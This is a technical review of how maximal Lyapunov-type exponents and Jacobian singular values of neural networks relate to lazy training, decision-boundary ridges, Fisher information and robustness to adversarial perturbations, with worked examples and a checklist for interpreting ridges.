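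Lazy training can make a network less accurate. In one experiment by Chizat and colleagues, a network learned to reproduce the labels that a smaller, three-neuron network had assigned to 100-dimensional inputs. Its errors on new inputs increased as larger initial weights made its training lazier. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, also performed worse in the lazy regime. The researchers consider it unlikely that laziness explains the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

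The test with random hidden weights shows that a wide network can classify without changing its hidden layers, but not that a fully trained wide network does so. Comparing the hidden weights before and after training would test this directly. A uniform exponent map fits lazy training well, because hidden weights that barely move leave the Jacobian close to its random starting point, but other networks could also have a uniform map. *Understanding machine learning through dynamical-systems methods*, Ludvig Storm's doctoral thesis (University of Gothenburg, October 2025), describes this regime more cautiously, saying that the embeddings "appear random".

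The exponential law also may not mark the start of laziness in general. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) studies ReLU networks through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Lazy training requires this kernel to stay constant. The paper calculates how much the kernel varies between random initializations, using the ratio of its mean square to its squared mean, which is 1 if there is no variation. For critical weights and few inputs, the formula gives 1.45 when the network is ten times as wide as it is deep, and 56 when width and depth are equal. The variation depends on the ratio L/N, so width only needs to grow in proportion to depth to keep the kernel predictable.

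At 20 layers, a width of ten times the depth is 200 neurons, whereas the crossover in the table is at 4 million. The two results need not conflict, because one concerns ReLU and the other tanh, and a kernel that is predictable at initialization does not necessarily stay constant during training. Seleznova and Kutyniok find that the kernel of a deep network can stay constant only in the ordered phase. Fitting targets that flip over a distance of 0.01 may also take so much training that the weights leave the region where the linear description holds. A width that satisfies a criterion for laziness at initialization does not guarantee a flat exponent map after training.

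### How training changes the initial exponents

Storm and colleagues trained networks with different initial weight variances. After training, the distribution of λ₁ over the inputs no longer depended on the initial variance, provided that the maximal exponent was not too large at the start. They call this a self-organizing effect.

In narrow networks, the distribution of exponents was centred on zero. The study attributes this to the ridges, arguing that a network with positive exponents at the boundary and negative ones elsewhere must have a distribution around zero, which also reduces vanishing and exploding gradients. The first part of this argument is incomplete, because having exponents of both signs only requires zero to lie somewhere within the range. A ridge 0.01 wide along a circle of radius 0.5 would cover less than 1% of the assumed square, so the background should dominate the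 average, and the fit makes the background negative in deep, narrow networks. The centre can be close to zero only if C_c is small or if the boundary affects the exponents at many inputs. The tails of the distribution also kept changing with further training, so the task alone does not determine its shape.

### From the plane to images

To see whether the same pattern holds for real data, Storm and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits and a separate test set of 10,000. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the input space has 784 dimensions. The network had 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons and a softmax layer with ten outputs, one per digit, and reached an accuracy of 98.88%.

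A grid over all 784 input dimensions is infeasible, because even two values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ points. The researchers therefore computed the exponent only at actual images. To arrange these images in a plane, they inserted a layer of two neurons just before the softmax layer and retrained these two layers while keeping the 16 hidden layers fixed. They then plotted each image using the weighted inputs of the two neurons, b₁ and b₂, as coordinates and coloured it by λ₁.

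The images formed ten clusters, one for each digit. The exponents were very small or negative at the centres of the clusters, and positive and much larger in areas around the clusters. One frame in the plot contains 93% of the correctly recognized zeros, and an enlargement of it shows the same pattern in more detail.

Positions in this plot have a different meaning from those in the map of the circle. The two extra neurons learned to separate the digits, so they would produce clusters whatever the exponents were. Images that are close together in the plot can be far apart in pixel space, because the layer reduces 20 numbers to two. The empty areas between clusters do not correspond to any region of the input space that the study examined. The plot also does not show stretching directions, so it cannot distinguish a ridge from a scattered set of sensitive images. It does show that typical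 images of a digit have lower exponents than those at the edge of their cluster.

Storm and colleagues compared the exponent with two other quantities to test whether sensitive images are close to decision boundaries. One was the classification error on the test set, which was higher for images with larger λ₁. If the accuracy of 98.88% refers to the test set, the network misclassified only 112 images, so the error rate within a narrow range of exponents is not very precise.

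The other quantity was the predictive uncertainty of an ensemble, a set of networks with the same layout but different initial weights. The study averaged the ensemble's probabilities for each digit and computed the entropy of the result,

H = −Σ ⟨pᵢ⟩ ln⟨pᵢ⟩,

where ⟨pᵢ⟩ is the average probability of digit i. H is 0 if every network is certain of the same digit, ln 2 or 0.69 if the average is split evenly between two digits, and ln 10 or 2.30 if all ten are equally likely. Images with large exponents tended to have high entropy. An even split can arise because every network hesitates between 4 and 9, or because half of them are sure of a 4 and the other half of a 9. In the second case, each network can be far from its own decision boundary, although the boundaries of different networks lie on different sides of the image.

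These correlations are good evidence that sensitive images are harder to classify, but they cannot establish that ridges locate the decision boundaries, which Storm and colleagues regard them as confirming. A ridge describes how the exponent varies around a single input, while the correlations compare different images. An ambiguous or unusual image might have a high exponent for reasons unrelated to its distance from a boundary. A direct check would start at an image near a boundary and compute λ₁ along a line that crosses it, to see whether the exponent peaks at the crossing. The most important comparison for flagging doubtful classifications is between the exponent and the network's own highest probability, which is available without computing any derivatives.

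The study includes one such path, which starts at an image of a 9 and follows an adversarial attack, a series of small pixel changes that push the network towards the answer 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the path approached the decision boundary and fell again after it. The images along the path are not in the training set, so the pattern extends at least some way beyond the data. The attack's direction also correlated with the stretching direction. Two random directions in 784 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so even a modest agreement would be far above chance.

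This single path between two digits is the closest the image experiments come to observing a ridge. The path may also favour the result, because an attack searches for changes that move the output quickly and so tends to pass through places where the network is sensitive. Straight lines between randomly chosen 9s and 4s would be a fairer sample. Panahi and colleagues have proved that in some cases the sensitivity is lowest on the boundary, so a peak at the crossing is not guaranteed.

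Because the ridges are hard to find in so many dimensions, Storm and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of the exponents to follow the effect of width. As the digit network became wider, the mean became positive and the standard deviation approached zero. Critical random weights also produce a uniform, positive exponent in a very wide network of this depth, so the result is consistent with a random embedding. However, the statistics again cannot be used to determine how far the hidden weights changed during training.

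The researchers repeated the analysis with other architectures and with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, and report similar conclusions. These photographs are harder to classify than digits, so the link between high exponents and errors is not limited to tasks that the network has almost completely solved. The link comes from comparing different images, however, so claiming a ridge in a photograph classifier would still require measuring the exponent along lines through the boundary.

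## When a ridge marks the decision boundary and when it does not

In the maps of Storm and colleagues, the ridge coincides with the decision boundary. Panahi and colleagues proved that whether the two must coincide depends on where the Jacobian ends, on the loss function and on how many classes compete at the boundary. In some cases the exponent is the same everywhere, and in others it is lowest on the boundary.

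### Direction and height

When a ridge marks a decision boundary, the stretching direction crosses the boundary at right angles, and the exponent is higher on the boundary than at nearby points on either side. The ridges of deep, narrow networks have both properties, but neither property implies the other, so each needs its own proof.

Most of the proofs assume that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction, and that all classes are equally common. They also assume ideal training, meaning that the network can represent the best possible output function and learns it from unlimited data. The network's probabilities then equal the true class probabilities at each input, and the exponent at the output depends only on the data and the loss, not on the hidden layers.

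### Two classes, measured at the probabilities

Suppose that the means of two such classes are a distance d apart, and let r be the signed distance of an input from the plane halfway between them. The logarithm of the ratio of the two Gaussian densities is the difference between the squared distances to the two means, divided by 2σ². That difference is 2dr, so the log odds are αr, with α = d/σ². The probability of the second class is therefore

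p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)),

and the boundary is the plane r = 0. The slope of p with respect to r is αp(1 − p), which gives the expansion

Λ₁ = (α/4) sech²(αr/2).

Because p depends on the input only through r, its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere. The expansion peaks at α/4 when r = 0 and falls symmetrically on both sides. In this case, both the direction and the height of the ridge identify the boundary.

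The exponent on the boundary is positive only if α exceeds 4. With α = 2, the peak expansion is 0.5, and a network with one hidden layer has an exponent of ln(0.5)/3, or −0.23, at the top of its ridge. A search for positive exponents would miss this boundary.

Panahi and colleagues checked the formula on a tanh network with four hidden neurons, trained with cross-entropy on 20,000 points. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The average expansion peaked at 0.507, where the theory gives 0.5, and the learned boundary was on average 0.02 input units from the ideal one. Ordinary training on a finite sample can therefore come close to the ideal when the data satisfy the assumptions.

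The result still holds if one class is more common, which adds a constant to the log odds and shifts the boundary and the peak together. It also holds near a curved boundary if the probability there depends on the distance r through the same formula. It does not hold for classes that never overlap, such as those inside and outside the circle in the experiments of Storm and colleagues. The true probability then jumps from 0 to 1, and no finite α describes it.

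When two classes have unequal spread, the peak in expansion moves off the decision boundary. For any two-class network, the expansion of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the length of the gradient of the log odds. The factor p(1 − p) peaks on the boundary, but the gradient's length is constant only in special cases, such as Gaussian classes with equal spread. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) studied a closely related quantity, the Fisher information, in which the gradient's length is squared. They found that its maximum moves towards the class with the larger variance.

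In one of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's examples, the inputs are single numbers, the class means are −1 and 1, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The boundary between the means is at 0.24. The Fisher information peaks at 0.81, and the expansion of the probability peaks at 0.58, where the wider class has a probability of 63%. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the Fisher peak is 0.10 from the boundary. They consider the displacement small for reasonably concentrated classes, but the first example shows that it can matter when classes overlap heavily.

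### Three classes, and a boundary that is a minimum

If the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle with side length d, and the other assumptions still hold, the output is a vector p of three probabilities. The singular values of its Jacobian with respect to the input are d/(√2 σ²) times the eigenvalues of the softmax Jacobian, G = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

On the boundary between two classes, each of them has probability a, and the third has 1 − 2a. The value of a is 1/3 where all three boundaries meet and approaches 1/2 far out along the boundary. The largest eigenvalue of G on the boundary is a, and moving along its eigenvector raises one of the tied probabilities and lowers the other. The corresponding input direction is parallel to the line between the two means, and therefore perpendicular to the boundary, so it identifies the boundary along its whole length.

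The height does not. A step of length s across the boundary changes the log odds of the tied classes by 2t, where t = ds/(2σ²). For small steps, the largest eigenvalue becomes

a(1 + ½ψt²), with ψ = 1 − 6a + 3(1 − 2a)²/(3a − 1).

The boundary is a ridge if ψ is negative, because the exponent then falls on both sides, and a valley if ψ is positive. At a = 0.35, ψ is −1.1 + 5.4 = 4.3, so the boundary is a valley. At a = 0.40, ψ is −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8, so it is a ridge. The switch occurs at a = (√57 − 3)/12, or about 0.379, so the boundary is a valley wherever the third class has a probability above about 24%.

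The two parts of ψ explain the effect. The part 1 − 6a is negative here and describes how sensitivity falls once one of the tied classes becomes more likely than the other. The other part comes from the second eigenvalue, which is 3a(1 − 2a) on the boundary. At a = 0.35 it is 0.315, almost as large as the first eigenvalue, 0.350. A step off the boundary couples the two directions, which raises the larger eigenvalue and lowers the smaller one. These shifts are larger when the eigenvalues are closer, and the factor 3a − 1 in the denominator is proportional to the gap between them.

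The valley is short and shallow. If each mean is two standard deviations from the centre of the triangle, the boundary is a minimum only within 0.15 standard deviations of the meeting point. At a = 0.35, the expansion on either side rises at most about 9% above its value on the boundary. The valley would hardly show on a coarse map, but it disproves the claim that a boundary always has the highest exponent in its neighbourhood.

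With more classes, the boundary can be a minimum for more inputs. Panahi and colleagues give a formula for ψ with any number of classes whose means are all equally far apart. When two of ten classes are tied and the other eight are equally likely, the formula gives a switch at a = 0.30, so the boundary is a minimum whenever the other eight classes together have a probability above 40%. An image that could be almost any digit is in or near this range, while one that is clearly either a 4 or a 9 is far from it.

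To test the three-class result, Panahi and colleagues trained another network with four tanh neurons on 21,000 points. As predicted, its exponent dipped at the boundary on a line through a = 0.35 and peaked there on a line through a = 0.40. They believe nobody had reported a boundary minimum before.

### Logits depend on the loss

Computing the exponent up to the logits instead of the probabilities can remove the ridge without moving the decision boundary. With two classes, the logit that minimizes expected cross-entropy is the log odds, αr, which has slope α at every input. The exponent is therefore the same everywhere, although the logit still changes sign at r = 0 and its gradient is still perpendicular to the boundary.

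Training the same output to match the targets −1 and +1 by squared error brings the ridge back. The best prediction is then the average target at each input, 2p − 1 = tanh(αr/2). Its expansion is (α/2) sech²(αr/2), twice that of the probability. The following table gives Λ₁ for α = 2.

| Endpoint and loss | On the boundary | At r = 1 | At r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
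| Logit, cross-entropy | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Unsquashed output, squared error | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

All three outputs in the table classify every input identically. The ridge appears wherever the measured output levels off on both sides of the boundary. The sigmoid causes this levelling when the measured output is the probability, and the training targets cause it under squared error.

Whether a ridge appears therefore depends on where the squashing function is applied as much as on the loss. In the circle experiments of Storm and colleagues, the output neuron applies a tanh. If such a neuron learned the ideal output tanh(αr/2) for two Gaussian classes, its weighted input would be αr/2, which has no ridge even though the loss is squared error. The Jacobian in these experiments stops at the last hidden layer, before the output neuron, so the squared-error theorem does not explain the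 ridges they show.

A perfectly flat logit map is also an idealization. The hidden values of a tanh network lie between −1 and 1, so the logit, a weighted sum of them, must eventually level off as r grows. A trained network can at best have a plateau of nearly constant exponents where most of the data lie. The edges of that plateau depend on where the hidden neurons saturate and need not be near any decision boundary.

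With several classes, the logits are also not unique, because adding the same function of the input to all of them changes the Jacobian but leaves every probability unchanged. Subtracting the average logit at each input removes this ambiguity. In the triangle model, the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian of the centred logits are then all equal to d/(√2 σ²). The exponent is therefore constant and has no ridge, and every direction within the plane of the three means is stretched equally. The difference between the two leading logits still has a gradient perpendicular to their boundary.

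### Hidden layers and what the readout ignores

The output may use only part of what the last hidden layer computes. Suppose a two-class network computes its logit as v·h(x) plus a constant, where h(x) is the vector of last-hidden-layer values and v is the vector of their output weights. Panahi and colleagues call the largest singular value of the Jacobian of h the hidden expansion, Λ_H. The task-visible expansion, Λ_T, is the length of the logit's gradient divided by the length of v. It measures only the change of h along v, so it cannot exceed Λ_H.

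Their counterexample has two inputs, two hidden neurons and the boundary x₁ = 0:

h(x) = ( tanh(x₁), tanh(2(x₁ − 1)) ), with the logit tanh(x₁).

The readout uses the first neuron and ignores the second, which is most sensitive at x₁ = 1. The two expansions are

Λ_T = sech²(x₁) and Λ_H = √( sech⁴(x₁) + 4 sech⁴(2(x₁ − 1)) ).

On the boundary, Λ_T is 1 and Λ_H is 1.01, so nearly all the stretching reaches the readout. At x₁ = 1, Λ_T has fallen to 0.42, but Λ_H has risen to 2.04. Λ_H peaks at about x₁ = 0.99, although the class does not change there. The stretching direction is perpendicular to this false ridge, so the ridge looks like a repelling structure in a fluid. Checking the direction rules out shear, but not stretching that is irrelevant to the classification.

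Where Panahi and colleagues introduce hidden and task-visible expansion, they mistakenly leave out the logarithm and print the hidden exponent as Λ_H divided by the number of layers. In this example, the printed formula gives 1.01 on the boundary instead of ln 1.01, which is about 0.01. The ridge stays in the same place because the logarithm preserves the order of the values, but the printed formula can never give a negative exponent. Their proofs use the logarithm correctly.

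Ordinary training can also produce ridges in a hidden layer where the class does not change. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small networks on logical operations such as AND. In one version, the inputs encode two angles, and the answer is 1 only if both are between 0 and 180 degrees. The hidden layer stretched the input space at the lines where either angle enters or leaves this range, but the output stretched it only at the boundary of the region where the answer is 1.

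If the second angle is out of range, the answer is 0 whatever the first angle is. The hidden layer is still sensitive as the first angle crosses its limit, so parts of the hidden ridge extend beyond the decision boundary. The readout may also respond to this change. For example, a network could compute AND with a logit of −3 if neither angle is in range, −1 if one is and +1 if both are. The step from −3 to −1 is task-visible in the sense of Panahi and colleagues, meaning that it changes the logit, but it does not change the class.

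The ridge also depends on where the Jacobian starts. Kuehn and Wöhrer followed points through a neural differential equation and, at each moment, computed the exponent over only the remaining time. The ridge began as a curve and became almost a straight line. A ridge computed from a later moment describes the states at that moment, so it cannot be laid over a map of the original inputs.

### Fine-tuning a network to have a hidden ridge

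A hidden ridge is guaranteed if the hidden expansion at every point off the boundary is smaller than the task-visible expansion at the nearest boundary point. The hidden expansion at the boundary point is at least as large as the visible one, so it must then exceed the hidden expansion nearby. Panahi and colleagues turned this condition into a method for fine-tuning a trained classifier, which adds three penalties to its usual loss:

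- The first applies wherever the task-visible expansion fails to fall by at least a factor of exp(−κD²) at a distance D from the boundary, where κ is a chosen rate.
- The second grows with the stretching perpendicular to v, which the readout ignores, and weighs it more heavily close to the boundary.
- The third keeps the logits close to those of the original network, so that the boundary stays where it is.

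A hidden ridge provably follows if the first two penalties are small enough at every point of a strip around the boundary. Training can check only a finite set of points, so a low loss does not establish that this condition holds. The proof also requires the ignored stretching to be exactly zero on the boundary, which is a strict condition for a real network to meet.

The test used two moons, a standard toy task whose two classes are interlocking crescents of points. A network with layers of four neurons trained for 500 epochs with cross-entropy. One copy then continued in the same way for 1,000 epochs, while another also received the new penalties. For each of 4,813 test points, the researchers compared the hidden expansion with its value at the nearest boundary point. With cross-entropy alone, the expansion was higher at the test point in 924 cases (19.2%). With the penalties, it was higher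 in only 6. Accuracy was 96.96% before fine-tuning and remained the same with the penalties, compared with 96.94% for the copy that continued with cross-entropy alone.

The first penalty is a weak constraint, because with κ = 0.1 the visible expansion has to fall by only 10% at a distance of 1. It was zero throughout the recorded fine-tuning, so it cannot have caused the improvement, which must come mainly from suppressing the stretching that the readout ignores. This supports the diagnosis behind the counterexample but does not test whether the first penalty is useful.

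The experiment shows that one can give a small network a hidden ridge without losing accuracy. Accuracy did not depend on having the ridge, since the network classified equally well when a fifth of the points violated the ordering. The comparison starts from a single pretrained network on two-dimensional data, so it remains open how well the method works on images.

### Local volume near boundaries

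Researchers in Riemannian geometry have studied the same question in different terms. They treat the Cauchy-Green tensor as a metric, a measure of distance that can vary from place to place. The square root of its determinant is the volume element, the factor by which the network enlarges a small region of inputs. The volume element combines all the singular values, whereas the maximal exponent uses only the largest.

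In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023), Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues measured the volume element of hidden layers during training. Their simplest networks had one hidden layer and separated points on either side of a sine curve. The volume element had no clear relation to the curve before training, but afterwards it was largest near the boundary, most clearly in the widest network, which had 250 neurons. The circle experiments, where ridges faded as width increased, therefore don't establish a general rule for moderate widths.

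One experiment with images measured magnification along straight lines from one picture to another. A 34-layer residual network, trained on small colour photographs to 92% accuracy, magnified the region near the boundary between a horse and a frog. The contrast grew from the first block of layers to the last. The network did not magnify the space between three correctly classified images of the same class. This is strong evidence that the peak near the boundary was not a response to blending, even though most images on a line between two pictures are unrealistic blends.

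The training method also matters. Barlow Twins and SimCLR both learn features without labels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that with Barlow Twins, the volume element again grew near the boundaries of a simple classifier trained on the features, but they found no clear pattern with SimCLR. They suspect that Euclidean distance is a poor choice for SimCLR because the method rescales the features.

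These findings support the idea that training concentrates sensitivity near boundaries, but they do not establish a ridge of the maximal exponent. The last hidden layer of the residual network has 512 neurons, so the logarithm of the volume element is a sum of 512 terms. If every singular value rises by 10%, the volume grows by a factor of about 10²¹, while the logarithm of the largest singular value rises by only 0.095. The smaller singular values can also vary differently from the largest. Kuehn and Wöhrer found the ridge of the maximal exponent on the boundary in two neural differential equations of different structure, but the maps of the second exponent differed noticeably between the two equations.

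In the triangle model, the volume and the maximal exponent can behave in opposite ways. At the probability endpoint, the product of the two nonzero eigenvalues of G is three times the product of the three probabilities. At a = 0.35, this product still peaks on the boundary, even though the largest eigenvalue has its minimum there. Along the boundary, the volume is greatest where all three classes meet, and the maximal exponent is lowest there. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the largest hidden volumes near points where several boundaries meet, but a map of λ₁ for the same networks might have shown a different pattern.

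### Fisher information and noisy neurons

Fisher information measures how quickly a probability distribution changes. For a classifier, it is the matrix

F(x) = Σ pₖ ∇ln pₖ (∇ln pₖ)ᵀ,

with one term per class. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) uses its leading eigenvector as the input direction in which a small step changes the predicted distribution most. In the two-class Gaussian model, the square root of its largest eigenvalue is (α/2) sech(αr/2), so the ridge has the same centre as that of the probability exponent but is broader.

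In *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification*, Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues (2026) plotted this matrix's Frobenius norm, which combines all the eigenvalues, for networks that first compress images of digits to two numbers. In the plane of those two numbers, the norm was high along the boundaries for two, three and four classes. The same norm has no valley at the boundary in the triangle model at a = 0.35. A step of t = 0.2 off the boundary raises the largest eigenvalue of G from 0.350 to 0.366 but lowers the sum of the squared eigenvalues from 0.222 to 0.217. The eigenvalues of F are proportional to those of G in this model, so the largest eigenvalue of F alone would show the valley.

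Peaks of this kind are unsurprising at the output. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that an output metric must in some sense magnify the space between correctly classified points of different classes, since the probabilities have to change somewhere between them. The metric at a hidden layer does not have to magnify that space.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal offer a reason why they might do it anyway. They assume that the hidden neurons are slightly noisy. Where the layer barely stretches the inputs, noise can make neighbouring inputs indistinguishable. This does little harm deep inside a class, but near a boundary it causes errors. For a wide layer and a one-dimensional input, the information about the class that the noise destroys is approximately

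½ ∫ (F_cat/F_code) P(x) dx.

Here P(x) is the density of inputs, F_cat is the Fisher information of the true class probabilities, and F_code is that of the noisy hidden values. If the noise has the same variance at every neuron, F_code is the Cauchy-Green tensor divided by that variance. Training that minimizes the loss should then make the hidden layer stretch inputs most where F_cat is large, which is usually near a boundary. Without noise, minimizing the loss does not favor stretching there, and the second neuron of the counterexample can stretch the inputs anywhere without raising the loss.

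They tested the prediction on handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and noise in the second layer. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, generated a sequence of 31 realistic images leading from a 4 to a 9. After training, the Fisher information of the noisy layer along this sequence, averaged over ten training runs, was greatest where the classification switched. A sequence from 1 to 7 gave the same pattern. This is fairer evidence of a peak at the boundary than the path of an adversarial attack. However, the test measures sensitivity only along the sequence, not in the direction of greatest stretching.

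### A checklist for reading a ridge

- **Identify the endpoint and what precedes it.** Two-class probabilities give a ridge almost automatically. For logits, look up the loss and whether a squashing function comes before or after the endpoint. If there are more than two classes, subtract the average logit first.
- **Locate the boundary independently.** Find where the predicted class changes, then compute the exponent along short lines that cross the boundary at right angles. Record the distance between the peak and the crossing, because unequal spread alone can separate them.
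- **Judge height by comparison with both sides.** The sign of the exponent is irrelevant, since a ridge can be negative throughout.
- **Check the stretching direction separately.** A perpendicular direction is compatible with a ridge, a valley or a constant exponent.
- **Look at the third-largest probability.** If it is above about 0.2, plot the Frobenius norm alongside Λ₁, in case the boundary is a minimum of the largest singular value only.
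- **In a hidden layer, plot Λ_T next to Λ_H.** This takes one extra backward pass per input. With several classes, use the difference between the two leading logits, and for v the difference between their output weights. A ridge that appears only in Λ_H does not mark the current decision.
- **Include lines that cross no boundary.** If the exponent also peaks between two images of the same class, something other than the decision is causing the peak.

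## Judging vulnerability to small perturbations from the exponent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network assigns it the wrong class. The maximal exponent measures the greatest growth of a tiny input change, and Kuehn and Wöhrer describe it as a local indicator of adversarial vulnerability. The exponent alone is not enough to judge whether an input is vulnerable, because an attack succeeds only if it moves the input across a decision boundary, which depends on how far away the boundary is as well as on how fast the output changes.

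### Margin divided by gradient

Suppose the sign of a logit z(x) decides between two classes. Its absolute value |z(x)| is the margin. For a small change ξ to the input,

z(x + ξ) ≈ z(x) + ∇z(x)·ξ.

The right-hand side reaches zero when ∇z·ξ = −z. Since the dot product cannot exceed |∇z||ξ|, the change must have a length of at least

ρ(x) = |z(x)| / |∇z(x)|,

and a step of exactly this length along the gradient, or against it if z is positive, is enough. Panahi and colleagues call ρ the linear robustness radius. With a single logit as the endpoint, |∇z| is the expansion Λ₁, so the exponent gives the denominator of ρ but not the numerator.

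An input with a gradient norm of 10 and a margin of 5 has a radius of 0.5. An input with a gradient norm of 1 and a margin of 0.1 has a radius of 0.1, so it is five times as close to the boundary. If the logit is the tenth layer, the exponents are 0.23 and 0, and ranking the inputs by exponent would wrongly make the first the more vulnerable. Multiplying all logits by 10 would also raise both exponents by 0.23 without moving the boundary or changing ρ, because the factor cancels in ρ.

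For two Gaussian classes and cross-entropy, the ideal logit is αr, where |r| is the input's distance from the boundary. This logit has the same expansion α at every input, so the exponent can't show how far an input is from the boundary. Dividing the logit's magnitude by the expansion, |αr|/α, gives that distance exactly.

With several classes, one computes the ratio for the difference between the leading logit and each of the others, and takes the smallest. The class with the second-highest logit does not always give the smallest radius. A lead of 2 over that class with a gradient norm of 1 gives a radius of 2, while a lead of 3 over another class with a gradient norm of 6 gives 0.5. The expansion of the whole logit vector can even be irrelevant. If z₁ = 10x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 10x₁ − x₂, then Λ₁ is 14.1 and the stretching direction is the first axis, but moving along that axis never changes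 the class, because z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂.

If the Jacobian is computed only up to the last hidden layer, vulnerability also depends on the output weights. Kuehn and Wöhrer warn that one must always interpret lower exponents together with the final layer, which can compensate by placing its classes closer together.

Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, objects to judging robustness by class changes alone. In Kent's example, equally large attacks move one model's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, and another's from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. The first output moves three times as far, but only the second changes class. The change in output matters if someone uses the probabilities themselves or if the task has no classes, but whether an attack can change the label depends on the distance to the decision boundary.

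### Finite changes

A derivative describes infinitesimal changes, and the boundary is a finite distance away. The linear radius is exact only if the gradient stays the same on the way there. Computing it from the probability p instead of the logit shows how badly it can fail. In the Gaussian case the margin is then |p − ½|, and dividing by the gradient norm gives

sinh(α|r|)/α.

With α = 2, the distance to the boundary estimated from the gradient is 0.26 when the true distance is 0.25, but 1.8 when it is 1 and 13.6 when it is 2. The estimate is too large far from the boundary because the sigmoid flattens there, which makes the gradient small.

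Saturated hidden neurons have the same effect at any endpoint. In the two-layer tanh example with the boundary x₁ = 0, the true distance of each input from the boundary is x₁. The table compares this distance with the linear radius computed before and after the last tanh, and with a certified radius, explained below.

| Input x | True distance | Linear radius after the last tanh | Linear radius before it | Certified radius |
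|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 42 | 6.8 | 0.48 |

The linear radius is too large here because the gradient becomes steeper towards the boundary. This happens wherever the boundary lies on a ridge of the same output, so the ridges that make boundaries visible also make inputs look safer than they are. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann tested the linear approximation on a seven-layer convolutional network for small colour photographs in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019). A normally trained network had large singular values near the test images and departed from its linear approximation much more than networks trained to resist attacks.

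A defence can also lower the gradient at the data without moving the decision boundary, which is called gradient masking. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, recall that many published defences failed after a few changes to the attack.

This is a reason to doubt one result of Panahi and colleagues. In their two-moons experiment, the penalties that produced a hidden ridge also raised the median linear radius from 0.95 to 2.18, which they count as improved robustness. Both networks separate the same two crescents with almost the same accuracy, so the true distances to the boundary are very unlikely to have doubled. The fine-tuned network's gradient falls off more steeply away from the boundary, and this alone increases ρ. Measuring the actual distance from each point to the boundary, which is easy in two dimensions, would show whether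 robustness improved.

### Certified bounds

Guaranteeing that no small change alters the class requires an upper bound on the gradient norm everywhere the change might lead. If the gradient norm is at most K within a distance R of the input, a step of length s < R changes the logit z by at most Ks, so no change shorter than both R and |z|/K can reach the boundary. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the logit over the whole input space, R can be infinite. The certified radii in the table use 4, the global Lipschitz constant of the logit before the last tanh, and are all below the true distance to the boundary.

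The local expansion cannot replace K in this argument, because it is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. A global upper bound is safe but often much too large. In the ten-layer networks of Scaman and Virmaux, a margin of 5 would give a radius of 0.29 using the largest gradient norm found on the grid, but only 0.00026 using the product of the layer norms. Roth and colleagues point out that even the exact global constant can be misleading, because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. Its global constant would come from that space and have little to do with its behaviour near the data.

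For large models, Kent proposes a quick estimate that divides the distance from the output to the nearest tie between classes by the model's average sensitivity. In an example with five classes, the distance is 0.474 and the sensitivity is 25, which gives a radius of 0.019. Kent acknowledges that this estimate substantially exceeds the certified radius, since an average is not an upper limit. The estimate also uses the same sensitivity for every input, which discards the local information in the exponent.

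An upper limit on the true distance to the boundary is easier to obtain, because the boundary can be no farther from the original input than any changed input that the network assigns to another class. A sound assessment therefore includes the distance to such an input alongside the linear radius, and a certified bound if one is available.

### The attacker's norm

The exponent measures the input change by its Euclidean length, but many attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel. Under that limit, the best first-order attack changes every pixel by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of the derivative with respect to that pixel. The denominator of the linear radius is then the sum of the absolute derivatives instead of the Euclidean norm of the gradient.

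Two images with the same expansion can need very different per-pixel changes to reach the decision boundary. For example, if both have 784 pixels, a margin of 5 and a gradient norm of 2.8, each has a Euclidean radius of 1.79. If the first image's derivatives are all 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.064 is enough to reach the boundary. If the second image's gradient comes from a single pixel, that pixel has to change by 1.79, which is 28 times as much and impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

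The new norm is as easy to compute as the old one for a single logit, but it can be much harder to compute for a whole layer. Roth and colleagues note that finding the greatest Euclidean growth under a per-pixel limit is NP-hard, so attacks and measurements in this norm rely on approximations.

### Singular vectors as directions of attack

The singular value decomposition explains why attacks tend to follow the leading singular vectors without being identical to them. If J is the Jacobian of the logits and e is the vector with 1 for the current class, −1 for its rival and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of their difference is

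Jᵀe = Σ Λᵢ (uᵢ·e) vᵢ.

Each input direction vᵢ is weighted by its singular value, so the strongly stretched directions usually dominate. The factor uᵢ·e measures how much the stretching favors the rival class, and it can be zero even for the largest singular value.

Roth and colleagues found this pattern in their convolutional networks. Adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, and less with those with smaller singular values. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on adversarial examples is equivalent to penalizing the largest growth of the Jacobian. The equivalence is exact only if the attack stays within one linear patch of a ReLU network, but their experiments suggest that it still holds approximately for attacks that go well beyond the patch.

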